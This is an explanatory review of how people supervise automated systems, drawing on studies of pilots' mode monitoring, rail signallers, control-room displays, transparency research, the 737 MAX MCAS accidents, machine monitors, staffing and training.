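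The argument is very strong against redoing the work, as the 720 orders show, but weaker against other kinds of checking. It also does not cover all automation. Pilots can hold a steady altitude themselves, so they can judge how well an autopilot does it. Finally, the argument applies only to checking the process. An operator who cannot control the tank as well as the computer does can still check the tank's inputs and actuation with a sight glass or a flow meter.

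When people must follow the details of a computer's decisions, Bainbridge proposes making the computer easier to follow. It should use methods and criteria that the operator understands, and work slowly enough for the operator to keep up, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the step where the disagreement begins. Slowing the computer down may not be worthwhile if it is used for its speed.

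Plausibility tests offer another reply, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, anyone can confirm that a delivery van's route includes all 30 stops and gets the driver home by six, though few people could plan the best route. Tests with limits set in advance can also settle some disagreements. The person overrules the computer if its plan breaks a firm limit, such as by sending a train onto closed track, but lets the plan stand if it only looks inefficient. However, a plan can pass every test and still be wrong.

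A controller may calculate ten commands a second, which is too many for a person to check, but a person has time to check a few dozen mode changes in an hour. A supervisor who checks only these transitions knows that the right rule is in force, but not whether the computer applies it correctly every time.

Machines can also do the monitoring, which Bainbridge thought essential wherever somebody has to notice a rare event quickly. She suggested automatic alarms with sounds, and even alarms on the alarms, but also asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. On Spanair 5022, a fault had disabled the alert that should have warned the crew that the flaps were set wrong. A supervisor who relies on a machine monitor needs a way to find out that it has failed, such as testing it at the start of each shift.

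If a machine misses one fault in 100 and a supervisor independently misses half of the faults the machine misses, together they miss one in 200. The gain disappears if both rely on the same faulty source, as on the Royal Majesty, and designers of machine monitors have to allow for that.

### Do pilots read the mode display?

The most direct evidence on whether people check the process comes from tracking pilots' eyes. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested 20 pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for two US airlines. According to Mumaw's talk *What's it doing now?* (2000), given early in the analysis, they wanted to know whether monitoring fails because pilots look in the wrong places or because they don't know enough about the automation.

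Ten captains and ten first officers each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that did not move. They used real airline checklists and received instructions from an air traffic controller, while an experimenter acted as the other pilot. The researchers added events that made the automation harder to follow, such as late runway and altitude changes. They recorded where the pilots looked and tested their understanding of the automation afterwards.

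One event left the aircraft cruising in VNAV ALT, the mode in which it does not start its descent. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in VNAV PTH before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the VNAV ALT label during the cruise but done nothing about it. The remaining seven had not looked at it, or the eye tracker had lost their data.

The researchers also made the mode display show the wrong mode for that part of the flight, three times per pilot and for several minutes each time. Pilots looked at the display on 31 of the 60 occasions, but a pilot said it was wrong on only one. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots either looked at the display without noticing which mode it showed, or read it but did not understand the mode well enough to object. A pilot might also have had doubts and kept quiet, particularly with an experimenter in the next seat.

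Pilots often did not see ordinary mode changes either. For 34% of the changes they made themselves, they did not look at the display within 20 seconds. The figure was 31% for automatic changes they had reason to expect and 40% for less expected automatic changes, which most needed a check.

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker ran a similar study with complete two-pilot crews. Six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, so that each pilot had a turn at flying. Airline policy required a pilot to notice each mode change, confirm it on the display and then call it out. The 12 flights included 521 mode changes but only 146 callouts. In 114 of those callouts, the pilot who made the call had not looked at the display first. For another 44 changes, the pilots said something less formal about the mode.

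The eye tracker captured usable data for 418 of the changes, and pilots failed to look at 40% of these within 20 seconds. The two studies agree despite using different aircraft and crews, which gives some confidence in the result, but both were small and took place in simulators. Pilots who know that a researcher is recording their eye movements may also look around more carefully than they would on a routine flight.

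A pilot who calls out a mode without looking at its label may still know what the label shows. Having just pressed the button for that mode, the pilot knows which label should appear. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* makes the general point that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can know what it shows without looking. But a pilot who makes a callout from memory is only reporting what they intended. If the button press did not register, the pilot will announce a mode that isn't active, and a colleague who trusts the callout will be wrong too.

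Pilots spent much more time looking at outcomes than at the mode display. In the 747 study, those flying an approach on autopilot spent 9% of their time looking at airspeed, 7% at altitude and 2% at the mode display. A short label takes less time to read than a moving scale, so 2% might have been enough if pilots had looked at the right moments, but the changes they missed suggest that they often didn't.

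A second pilot may not fill many of these gaps, because pilots' attention isn't independent. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, tracked both pilots' eyes in 17 Boeing 737 crews during approaches, half of them on autopilot. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked at the attitude display for an average of 48 seconds, compared with 213 seconds when flying by hand. The monitoring pilot's time on it also fell, from 59 seconds to 40, and both pilots looked at the navigation display for longer instead. If two pilots each missed 40% of mode changes independently, both would miss only 16%. But two people who shift their attention in the same direction leave the same things unwatched, so the crew's combined miss rate could stay much closer to 40%.

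### How long can people keep checking?

Laboratory research suggests that nobody can watch continuously for long. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Mumaw and colleagues cite later work in which performance declined within 15 minutes, even without interruptions. An American airline pilot can be on duty for up to 14 hours, so the NASA report concludes that urging pilots to stay vigilant will not work.

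Part of the problem is mind-wandering, or thinking about something other than the task. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier work in which mind-wandering became more frequent after only 20 minutes of supervising an automated system. Casner and Schooler found that airline pilots' minds wander too, but suggest that pilots may be able to suppress this when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. If so, that is a good reason to concentrate checks at transitions.

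Complacency is a different problem, in which people rely too heavily on automation because it rarely fails. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) lists it with falling vigilance and poor awareness of what the system is doing, among the difficulties people have when they supervise a task instead of performing it. Looking less often at reliable equipment is complacency only when the gap between checks grows longer than the time margin allows. The attendant who reads the cold-store thermometer every hour instead of every ten minutes is still checking often enough.

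Rare failures are difficult to study in a laboratory because participants would have to wait too long for one. For their 2022 study, Somon and colleagues made 40% of the automation's decisions wrong. Eighteen people saw which way a simulated aircraft was about to turn and judged whether the turn would avoid the obstacles, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. The simulation froze until the person answered. Each participant judged 300 decisions in two sessions of about an hour and a quarter.

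The researchers expected a stronger electrical response when people detected an error than when they saw a correct decision, but it was weaker. They also expected alpha activity, a brain rhythm related to attention, to increase by the end, but it decreased. Nobody yet has a dependable brain signal that shows when a supervisor has stopped checking. People who see four wrong decisions in every ten also have little reason to become complacent, so we can learn little from the experiment about someone who has watched an autopilot work correctly for years.

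In real jobs, supervisors also have other work. The monitoring pilot talks to air traffic control, runs checklists and updates the flight computer, sometimes all within a few minutes. Mumaw and colleagues cite an industry review of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of the aircraft's speed or attitude. In every one, something had distracted the crew from the flight path. Most uneventful flights have distractions too, so the review doesn't show how much they raise the risk, but it does show that distraction, and not only boredom, is a threat to monitoring.

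### Watching rail signallers at work

The best evidence from live work comes from British railways. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied signallers who supervise Automated Route Setting, a computer system that sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The system does not show which route it will set next, so signallers must predict it from experience. They can set a route before the system does, or stop it from controlling a section of track.

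A researcher sat with 21 signallers in four control centres and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. The 24 sessions lasted 90 minutes each and all took place in the late afternoon. Every signaller had at least five years' experience with the system.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16% to 73% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting, reading or making tea | 22% | 4% to 66% |
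| Planning, such as consulting the timetable | 11% | 3% to 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% to 19% |
| Communicating about trains | 8% | Under 1% to 21% |

In a pilot study, the researchers noticed five levels of monitoring, from a signaller sitting up with a hand on the trackerball and eyes fixed on one spot to one leaning back with both hands behind his head. Five levels were too many to record in real time, so they coded monitoring as active when the signaller sat up and passive when he sat back. In a test of the method, two observers agreed on 80% of their codes.

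Signallers spent 21% of their time in active monitoring, in spells averaging 13 seconds, and 27% in passive monitoring, in spells averaging 27 seconds. Active monitoring tended to occur between interventions, and passive monitoring during quiet periods. Balfe and colleagues suggest that switching between the two could be an efficient strategy, with signallers concentrating when they expect to make a decision and saving effort when they don't. Signallers often intervened after a passive spell, so they must have been taking in some information. However, posture is only a rough guide to attention, because someone sitting back may be following every train or thinking about something else.

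These signallers watched in short spells and kept coming back, rather than trying to do what the laboratory studies found impossible. Nobody left the workstation for longer than 2 minutes 55 seconds, and the longest anyone sat at the desk without doing any signalling work was 4 minutes 35 seconds. These were their longest gaps between checks, and whether they were short enough to meet the timing condition depends on how quickly a wrong route causes trouble.

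The observations can't show whether the signallers would have caught a serious mistake, because nothing serious happened. Thirteen sessions ran completely smoothly, and the three with larger infrastructure problems were only slightly affected. In the simulator studies, the researchers knew exactly when each mode changed and could count how many changes the pilots missed, but nobody has a comparable count for live signalling.

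The signallers differed widely in how much they monitored, even at the same workstation at the same time of day, so monitoring seems to have depended more on the person than on the traffic. It was not related to how much they trusted the system. The differences were clearest for intervention, where signallers who intervened less than others at the same workstation were more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions.

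The signallers rated their own understanding of the automation, and nobody tested it, so the ratings don't show that people who understand the automation can safely leave it alone. Those who intervened least were also more likely to agree that the system gives explicit information about its planned actions, although it does not show its next route. Their confidence may have come partly from rarely intervening.

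Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to agree that, when unsure about one of the computer's decisions, they were confident the computer was right. Deferring to the computer is one way to settle Bainbridge's question of whose decision should stand, but it discourages signallers from checking the decisions they doubt. The finding is weak because the researchers made 57 comparisons, covering 19 statements for each of three activities, and two or three would look significant by chance. Only two of the quiet-time comparisons looked significant, compared with seven for intervention.

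## How should displays, staffing and working conditions differ?

British signallers had to predict what their route-setting system would do next, but their screens lacked some of the information they needed, and more attention would not have supplied it. Employers therefore have to provide more for parallel checking than for outcome checking.

| | Outcome checking needs | Parallel checking also needs |
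|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A measurement of the result from an independent source | Each input value, labelled with the sensor, file or person it came from |
| Comparison | Acceptable limits, marked beside the value | The current mode, the next mode and what will trigger the change |
| Change over time | A trend long enough to show slow drift | Commands shown separately from actual positions |
| Alarms | A limit that leaves time to recognise the problem and act | A warning when an expected change does not happen |
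| Control | A way to stop the automation or undo its work | A way to correct one step without switching everything off |
| Staffing | Someone free to respond | Few enough systems per person to follow each one |

### Limits, trends and alarms

Many control rooms fall short of even the first column. For *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, Smallman and Cook (2013) interviewed staff at an oil refinery and a chemical plant, as well as 27 experts on military drones and other unmanned systems. The usual display in a process plant is a diagram of the pipes and vessels with live readings scattered over it. A reading of 71 does not show whether the value was 70 or 50 an hour ago, so operators have to remember the earlier value or write it down. Nuclear operators have printed out their screens and written later values on the paper,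 and drone operators reported noting starting values to compare with current ones.

The alarms on these displays usually sound when one reading crosses a fixed threshold, whatever else is happening, so a single crisis can set off many at once. Smallman and Cook call this reactive monitoring, because people start to diagnose a problem only after the alarm, when they are short of time. In proactive monitoring, people decide beforehand which few indicators matter and look for departures from normal.

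To support this, the researchers designed a small symbol for each indicator. A bar shows how far the value is from normal, a triangle shows its direction, a bold outline means it is getting worse, and the colour shows whether it has reached an alarm limit. The symbols should help supervisors compare many indicators quickly, but supervisors who track the wrong ones may find a fault later than they otherwise would. The paper reports controlled tests of a related set of military symbols, but not of these symbols.

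The evidence is better on how to help supervisors who have other duties. In the researchers' earlier experiments, people watching a live picture of naval airspace were poor at reporting what had changed during an interruption, and an instant replay made them worse. A list of changes detected by the computer worked far better, although the participants underestimated how useful it was. A supervisor returning from a phone call could use such a list. The participants' misjudgment also suggests that asking people which display they like best is a poor way to choose one.

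The alarm limit should come from the time people need. For a value that rises towards harm:

alarm limit = harmful value − fastest likely rise × time to recognise and act

The cold-store attendant needs 130 minutes to recognise a problem and get the standby unit running. At 1°C an hour, the air warms by about 2.2°C in that time, so the alarm has to sound by −20.2°C to keep the food below −18°C. If a heatwave doubles the rate, it has to sound by −22.3°C. An alarm at −19°C would leave the attendant only one hour, even at the slower rate. But routine defrosting will set off the alarm more often if its limit is closer to the normal temperature of −24°C.

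### Inputs, modes and positions

A display can show a value without showing what depends on it. On flight 1951, a label such as "autothrottle height: left altimeter" would have shown that the autothrottle was using the captain's erroneous reading of −8 feet. The label also has to change conspicuously when the source does, unlike the small "DR" on the Royal Majesty's receiver, which was easy to miss.

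Barshi asks designers to show the automation's state, any coming transition, and any case where the conditions for that transition are not met. The last would help people notice when an expected change has not happened. For example, if an aircraft should level off in 20 seconds, the display could count down and warn the crew if the mode did not change.

Supervisors also need to know how their own orders will change what the automation does next. An April 2026 paper on military AI from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, describes a second Patriot accident. After the system shot down the Tornado, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. A tactical director then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, and the system automatically engaged a friendly aircraft. He either did not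 know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. A display could have shown him the effect before he gave the order.

A display can show commands separately from positions simply by putting two marks on one scale, a hollow one for where the valve should be and a solid one for where it is. Three Mile Island would have needed a position sensor for this, because the existing light showed only the signal sent to the valve. A gap between the marks is normal while the valve is moving, so the display should also show how long the gap has lasted.

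### Does showing more help?

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how far a system shows its supervisor what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. More transparency may mean more work for supervisors, since every addition gives them something else to read. In the joystick experiment, supervisors did no better when they could see the command.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experimental studies that compared more transparent automation with less transparent automation in safety-critical work. Just over half were military. The studies measured performance, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, though few measured all three.

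| What participants did | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the automation's proposals | 6 | Usually better at telling good proposals from bad; mixed effects on speed | Measured in only one study, with conflicting results | No change |
| Supervised the automation and stepped in | 5 | Mostly better | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one study |
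| Only watched | 6 | Measured in only one study, which found no effect | Mixed | Mixed |

The results are most encouraging where people had a decision to make. They provide the least evidence about watching alone, which takes up much of a supervisor's day. Another weakness is that 12 of the 17 studies used non-experts, mostly students and members of the public. The way researchers measured awareness also mattered. In one study, tests of what participants knew about the situation showed an improvement, but participants' ratings of their own awareness did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

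Later research is more positive about transparency's effect on performance, but raises the separate concern that people may defer to the automation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that people decided faster, more accurately and with less effort when the automation was more transparent. Telling them how confident the automation was did not make them more accurate. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy but also made people depend more on the automation. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also warn that transparency can bias people towards agreeing with automated advice.

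That bias matters for someone whose job is to catch the automation's mistakes, because a clear explanation can make a wrong plan more persuasive. In one study in the 2022 review, airline pilots judged an automated planner's recommendations for where to divert aircraft. They checked the recommendations less when the planner was more transparent. They may have been skipping unnecessary checks or trusting the planner too much, and the number of checks alone can't show which.

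### What happened in the nuclear control room

The most realistic of these experiments used licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three of them in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*.

The first two experiments concerned automation that runs individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. The researchers showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned, added detailed displays for monitoring controllers and programs, and had the system announce what it was doing. Crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. Awareness did not improve in the first experiment, where the system reported which equipment had failed but not why. In the second, operators rated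 their awareness higher when the system also gave the reason.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting the whole plant from cold, and the crew had to step in if the agent was interrupted. One group of crews could judge the agent's progress only from the plant's readings. The other group also had separate displays of the agent's current step, planned actions, alerts and history. These displays did not improve awareness, workload or success at the task. Crews who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information.

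van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not follow both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, following the process made them worse at checking the outcome. But the third experiment changed both the type of automation and the place where the information appeared, so it cannot show which was responsible. Until someone separates the two, designers have good reason to put information about the automation beside the equipment it affects. They should also test whether crews using a new display still notice faults in the plant.

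Designers also lack a reliable method for deciding what to show. Eight of the 17 studies in the review used the same model, which has three levels. The first shows the system's current plans, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found the evidence for that model unconvincing, partly because designers had interpreted its levels differently.

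Their report also notes that some engineers use "transparency" to mean the opposite, automation so smooth that its user does not notice it. Electronic stability control, which helps a skidding car keep its grip, intervenes silently, and the report says there is little reason to show drivers how it works. It adds that trying to reveal everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload people. Hiding a function is risky, though, because its designers may be wrong to assume that nobody will ever need to intervene.

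### Wrong, strong and silent

Boeing made that assumption about a function called MCAS on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines made it more likely to pitch up too steeply, so MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from that sensor set off MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

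In 2024, Sidney Dekker, who had studied flight 1951, and David Woods used these accidents to describe automation that is wrong, strong and silent:

- **Wrong:** the automation acts correctly for the situation its data describe, but the real situation is different. Woods (2025) traces this idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about "literal-minded machines" in 1950.
- **Strong:** it has the authority to act by itself. MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could with their electric switches, and after stopping it could start again five seconds later.
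- **Silent:** people cannot easily see what it is doing or will do next. Before the first accident, the pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

They add that such automation is often difficult to direct. After the first accident, Boeing told pilots to switch off the electric trim, which MCAS used to move the stabiliser, and to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. On the second accident flight, the aircraft was going so fast that the crew could not turn the wheel against the force of the air. They switched the electric trim back on, which allowed MCAS to push the nose down again.

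Dekker and Woods want designers to make the automation's present and future actions easy to see, and to let people redirect it without taking over completely. They also argue that the system under review should include its sensors, alerts and supervisors, because someone who looked only at the software could claim that MCAS had not failed. Companies should treat misbehaviour like that of MCAS as a major hazard in every risk analysis and test programme, instead of handling each case as an isolated design error.

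Barshi reads their argument as a call to remove at least the "silent" part, since nobody can guarantee that automation will never be wrong. The second accident shows the limits of that remedy, because pilots had been told about MCAS by then and the crew still could not regain control. Better displays help only if the controls also give people enough power to act on what they see.

### Machines that monitor machines

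A second computer can take over some of the checking, and it can respond much faster than a person. In a car with an electronic throttle, no cable connects the accelerator pedal to the engine. The main processor reads the pedal and commands the throttle to open by a certain amount. A monitor on a separate chip can check it as follows:

1. It reads the same inputs, such as the positions of the accelerator and brake pedals.
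2. It works out which throttle openings are permissible.
3. It compares the main processor's command with that range and checks that the processor is still running.
4. If either check fails, it resets the main processor or closes the throttle through its own connection.

Suppose the driver is braking at a speed of 30 metres a second when the main processor freezes with the throttle 60% open. The monitor allows at most 10% throttle while the brake is on, so it closes the throttle after a tenth of a second, during which the car travels 3 metres. If a driver took a second and a half to react, the car would travel 45 metres in that time.

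The monitor must be able to act without relying on the main processor. If it could only signal the processor to restart itself, a frozen processor would not respond. DO-178B, a standard for aviation software, likewise requires that the failure causing a hazard not also disable the monitor.

Checking a range is simpler than repeating the whole calculation, so engineers can keep the monitor's software short and test it thoroughly. But like a signaller's plausibility test, a range check accepts any wrong command that falls within the range.

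The second processor also cannot detect a fault that it shares with the main processor. If both read one pedal sensor that has stuck at 40%, both will interpret the reading as a request to accelerate. Having the second processor read the sensor again would catch a reading error in the main processor, but detecting a fault in the sensor itself takes a second sensor with its own wiring. On the 737 MAX, a monitor that used the same faulty sensor would have approved every MCAS command.

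A shared specification causes a similar problem. If it sets the permissible opening too high, or omits the case where a driver presses both pedals, two teams can follow it perfectly and build the same mistake into both processors, even if the chips and programmers are different.

The person still has to check the goal, since a monitor will accept a throttle command that takes the car to 130 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. Someone also has to test the monitor. After it acts, the driver has to deal with the result, which may mean steering off a busy motorway in a car without power.

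### How many systems can one person supervise?

When Cook and Smallman (2013) wrote *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, two or three people operated each US military drone, and the Department of Defense wanted one person to supervise several. An earlier attempt to let operators control more than one Predator drone had limited success. The Air Force's three largest drone types had 9.31 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.03 across all its aircraft. Cook and Smallman saw the higher rate as a reason for concern about adding more vehicles, but the figures do not show how many of the accidents were related to staffing.

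A rough limit comes from the time that checks take:

systems per person = checking interval × share of time free for checking / time per check

Suppose each delivery drone needs a check every three minutes, and radio calls and planning take half of the supervisor's time. That leaves 90 seconds for checks in every three minutes. One person can supervise 18 drones if an outcome check of position, height and battery takes 5 seconds, but only two if following the inputs, mode, commands and actuation takes 40 seconds.

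Both figures hold only if nothing goes wrong. If each drone needs four minutes of help once every ten flying hours, a supervisor with 18 drones gets a request about every 33 minutes. About one time in nine, a second request arrives before the supervisor has finished the first. With two drones, that happens about one time in 150. But four minutes is longer than the checking interval, so even a supervisor with two drones will miss a check on the other drone unless a colleague or an alarm covers it.

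Employers have reason to be cautious about filling a supervisor's quiet time with more systems. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. A supervisor with a light workload can therefore be less ready to take over, and more systems would spread their attention further.

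Someone checking outcomes can rely on a good alarm to alert them after a long quiet spell, as long as they stay awake and close to the controls. For someone checking in parallel, the length of each unbroken period of watching matters as well as the length of the shift, because attention to a quiet display can fade within half an hour. Two people could alternate every 30 minutes between following the automation and doing other work. At each handover, they would need to cover the current mode, the next expected change and anything that looked odd. Otherwise the second person may inherit a mistake, as happened on the Royal Majesty when one watch officer relieved another.

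### The minimum time to decide

Even a supervisor with only one system needs enough time for each decision. ARI's paper proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI is an advocacy group, and its proposal had no legal force when it was published in April 2026.

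ARI bases the figure on research into how quickly people can understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It says that people need at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding, and that extra time helps considerably up to about seven seconds. It also quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that people can often approve targets without much delay because they don't have to steer the weapon.

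The proposed five-second minimum may be too short by ARI's own reasoning. The paper says elsewhere that human control means little when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, because the operator cannot assess and override a recommendation in time. It says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put their decision time at about a minute. If the inquiry was right, a five-second minimum would have made no difference.

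ARI accepts that time alone is not enough and also calls for training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect operators to question the system. The rule would also need to limit how fast recommendations arrive. If a system proposes 12 targets a minute, an operator who spends five seconds on each has no time to look at anything else.

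## How should supervisors be trained for each kind of monitoring?

Supervisors need to know what the automation should be doing, even when a good display shows them what it is doing. For outcome checking, most of that knowledge fits on a card. Parallel checking requires supervisors to understand how the automation works, which takes longer to learn and is harder to test.

### Two courses for the same cold store

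In the frozen-food store, the food must stay below −18°C, and the attendant needs 130 minutes to recognise a problem and get the standby unit running. An attendant who will check only outcomes has to learn the limit, how to read a trend, and when to step in. An instructor can teach much of this on paper. If the thermometer read −22°C an hour ago and reads −21°C now, the air will reach −18°C in three hours, which leaves 50 minutes to spare. If it now reads −20.5°C instead, the air will reach −18°C in 100 minutes, so the standby unit will come on too late and the attendant also has to start moving food.

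A technician who will check in parallel needs all of that, and also has to know each state the controller can be in, what ends it, and how it can go wrong. For example, a controller might stop the compressor every six hours to melt ice off the cooling coil. It ends the defrost when a sensor on the coil reads 8°C, usually after 15 minutes, or after 30 minutes whatever the sensor reads. The best way to practise is to write down what should happen next and when, then watch. If a defrost starts at 02:00, a trainee might write "compressor restarts about 02:15". If the compressor restarts at 02:30 instead, the defrost has run to its 30-minute limit, and the trainee has good reason to suspect the coil sensor. An outcome check would have missed this because the food is still frozen.

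| | Outcome checking | Parallel checking |
|---|---|---|
| What trainees learn | Limits, normal rates of change, when to step in | Inputs, modes, what triggers each change, common failures |
| What they practise | Judging from a trend how much time is left | Predicting the next step, then comparing |
| How to test them | Give them readings and ask what they would do | Stop a simulation and ask what comes next, or insert a fault |
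| When to retrain them | When the limits or the equipment for responding change | Also when a software update changes the automation's rules |

Even the simpler course may not produce the intended result. In their 2020 review of monitoring training for NASA, Mumaw and colleagues describe a web lesson that taught helicopter pilots to call out when they were 500, 200 and 100 feet from a target altitude. In a simulator afterwards, the trained pilots made more of these calls than a control group, but the groups did not differ in how often or how far they overshot their altitudes. With 11 pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The result is still a reason to measure whether trainees prevent the bad outcome as well as whether they perform the check.

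### Does it help to have controlled the system first?

Many supervisors now watch a machine do a job they used to do by hand. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills Between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested whether that experience helps them detect failures. People either tracked a moving target on a screen or watched an autopilot track it, and had to detect changes in how the system responded to control. Those who had first controlled the system were better at detecting these failures when they later monitored it than those who had only monitored. This is probably because people who steer a system learn how it should respond to each movement.

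This supports giving supervisors some manual practice, but the failures in the experiment were changes in how a simple system felt to control. Flying by hand teaches a pilot how quickly an airliner loses speed at idle thrust, but not which altimeter the autothrottle uses or what ends a particular autopilot mode.

Manual practice is also becoming harder to arrange. Bainbridge pointed out that automated equipment is often a poor place to learn. Manual operators can start with easy tasks and progress to difficult ones, whereas operators of an automated system may have nothing to do until something goes badly wrong. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) lists this among its unresolved problems and leaves open whether Patriot operators should first learn on a less automated version of the system.

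Hands-on control may not always be necessary. In another study in the NASA review, private pilots took a short course on awareness and workload. One group practised by flying a simple simulator, while a second watched videos of the same flights and imagined being the pilot. In a more realistic simulator, both groups were much more aware of their situation than an untrained group, by similar margins, but neither managed workload better than the untrained group. Both trained groups learned the same concepts, so the lessons may have mattered more than the practice. These results don't conflict with Kessel and Wickens's, because this study measured awareness and theirs measured the detection of failures.

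### Practising with automation that fails

Supervisors of reliable automation may go years without seeing it fail, so some courses include deliberate failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tried this with 24 people supervising a simulated process plant. A computer aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that it could be wrong. The first group later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice, but still did not check all of it.

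The wrong advice in the final test was again a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would carry over to another kind of failure, such as an alarm that never sounds. Supervisors need it to carry over because an instructor can't rehearse every fault with them.

Hawley and colleagues warn against simply adding past surprises to the training scenarios, because trainees may learn to recognise only those events. Each surprise should represent a class of similar ones. They also estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to game it.

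An instructor could test whether training carries over to faults the trainees haven't practised. Trainees at the cold store might practise with a faulty sensor, a wrong setpoint and a defrost that runs too long, then take a test in which the controller commands the compressor to start and it doesn't. Those who have learned only the three practised faults will probably miss the new one, but those who have learned to compare each step with what they expect have a fair chance of finding it.

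Trainees also need to know where failures are likely. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which people coped with imperfect automation if they had learned beforehand how and why it went wrong. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in every 100 decisions. A supervisor who knows only this has to check all 100. If all ten mistakes fall among 20 decisions of one recognisable kind, a supervisor who knows that can concentrate on those 20. But the reliability of such a rule depends on how well the system was tested, and Hawley and colleagues want developers to push a system to its limits to find where it becomes unreliable. They are not sure that even well-prepared operators could adjust their trust to each situation.

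### What the NASA review supports

Mumaw and colleagues looked for training studies in aviation, surgery, air traffic control, driving and elite sport. They found few strong ones on pilots.

| What trainees were taught | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To copy an expert's eye movements, with cues showing where to look | Inexperienced pilots | They controlled the aircraft no better, and dropped the pattern when the cues stopped |
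| To look away from one task within two seconds | People doing two simple tasks at once | One version reduced long looks a day later, but nobody did the tasks better |
| Briefing and monitoring steps, which the airline also wrote into its procedures | One fleet at a regional airline, for a year | Better than a comparison fleet in simulator evaluations and flight checks |
| To notice, understand and think ahead, with two simulator flights and debriefings | 32 airline pilots, including a control group | The trained group improved and the control group did not |
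| Awareness and error management, in one day of classes | Eight crews, compared with 35 untrained crews | Scored 96% for thinking ahead, against 76% |

In a follow-up to the study of eye movements, the researcher taught people with no flying experience how an aircraft responds to its controls. They did much better than the more experienced pilots in the earlier experiments. The comparison is loose because the two groups took part in separate experiments, but it suggests that people look in the right places once they understand what they are looking for. Training the eyes directly does work in some sports. For example, young footballers took better penalties after learning to fix their gaze on the target and then on the ball. The same approach may suit pilots less well, because they have a whole flight deck to watch and questions that keep changing, while a penalty taker has one target and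 a few seconds.

The review therefore recommends against teaching scan patterns or spending training time urging pilots to be vigilant. It also does not recommend training pilots to switch attention between tasks, but it suggests spoken prompts and personal rules to help them do so. One pilot's rule was to move on after three failed attempts to enter something into the flight computer.

The review favours teaching pilots how the aircraft and its automation work, how to spot threats to the flight path, and how to plan ahead so that they are free to monitor at busy times. The advice on planning ahead has the least support. It rests more on reasoning than on trials, because the few studies that tried to train workload management or attention control did not succeed.

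Mumaw and colleagues propose a repeating cycle of concepts, briefing, simulation and debriefing. To teach pilots to manage an aircraft that is too high, an instructor would explain how the vertical navigation modes behave above the planned path, point out what to watch, run the descent, and then ask what the pilots expected and saw at each stage. On later flights, the briefing would contain fewer hints. A debriefing about the process can also show whether a good landing came from sound monitoring or from luck. The better programmes in the review used several of these steps but combined them with other changes, so it is hard to say how much each step contributes.

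The review also suggests a way for pilots to share expectations, so that the monitoring pilot has something definite to check. The flying pilot states the next objective, any threat to it, which readings matter, and when the monitoring pilot should speak up. For example, the flying pilot might ask to be told if the autopilot has not returned to its path-following mode by 15 miles before a waypoint.

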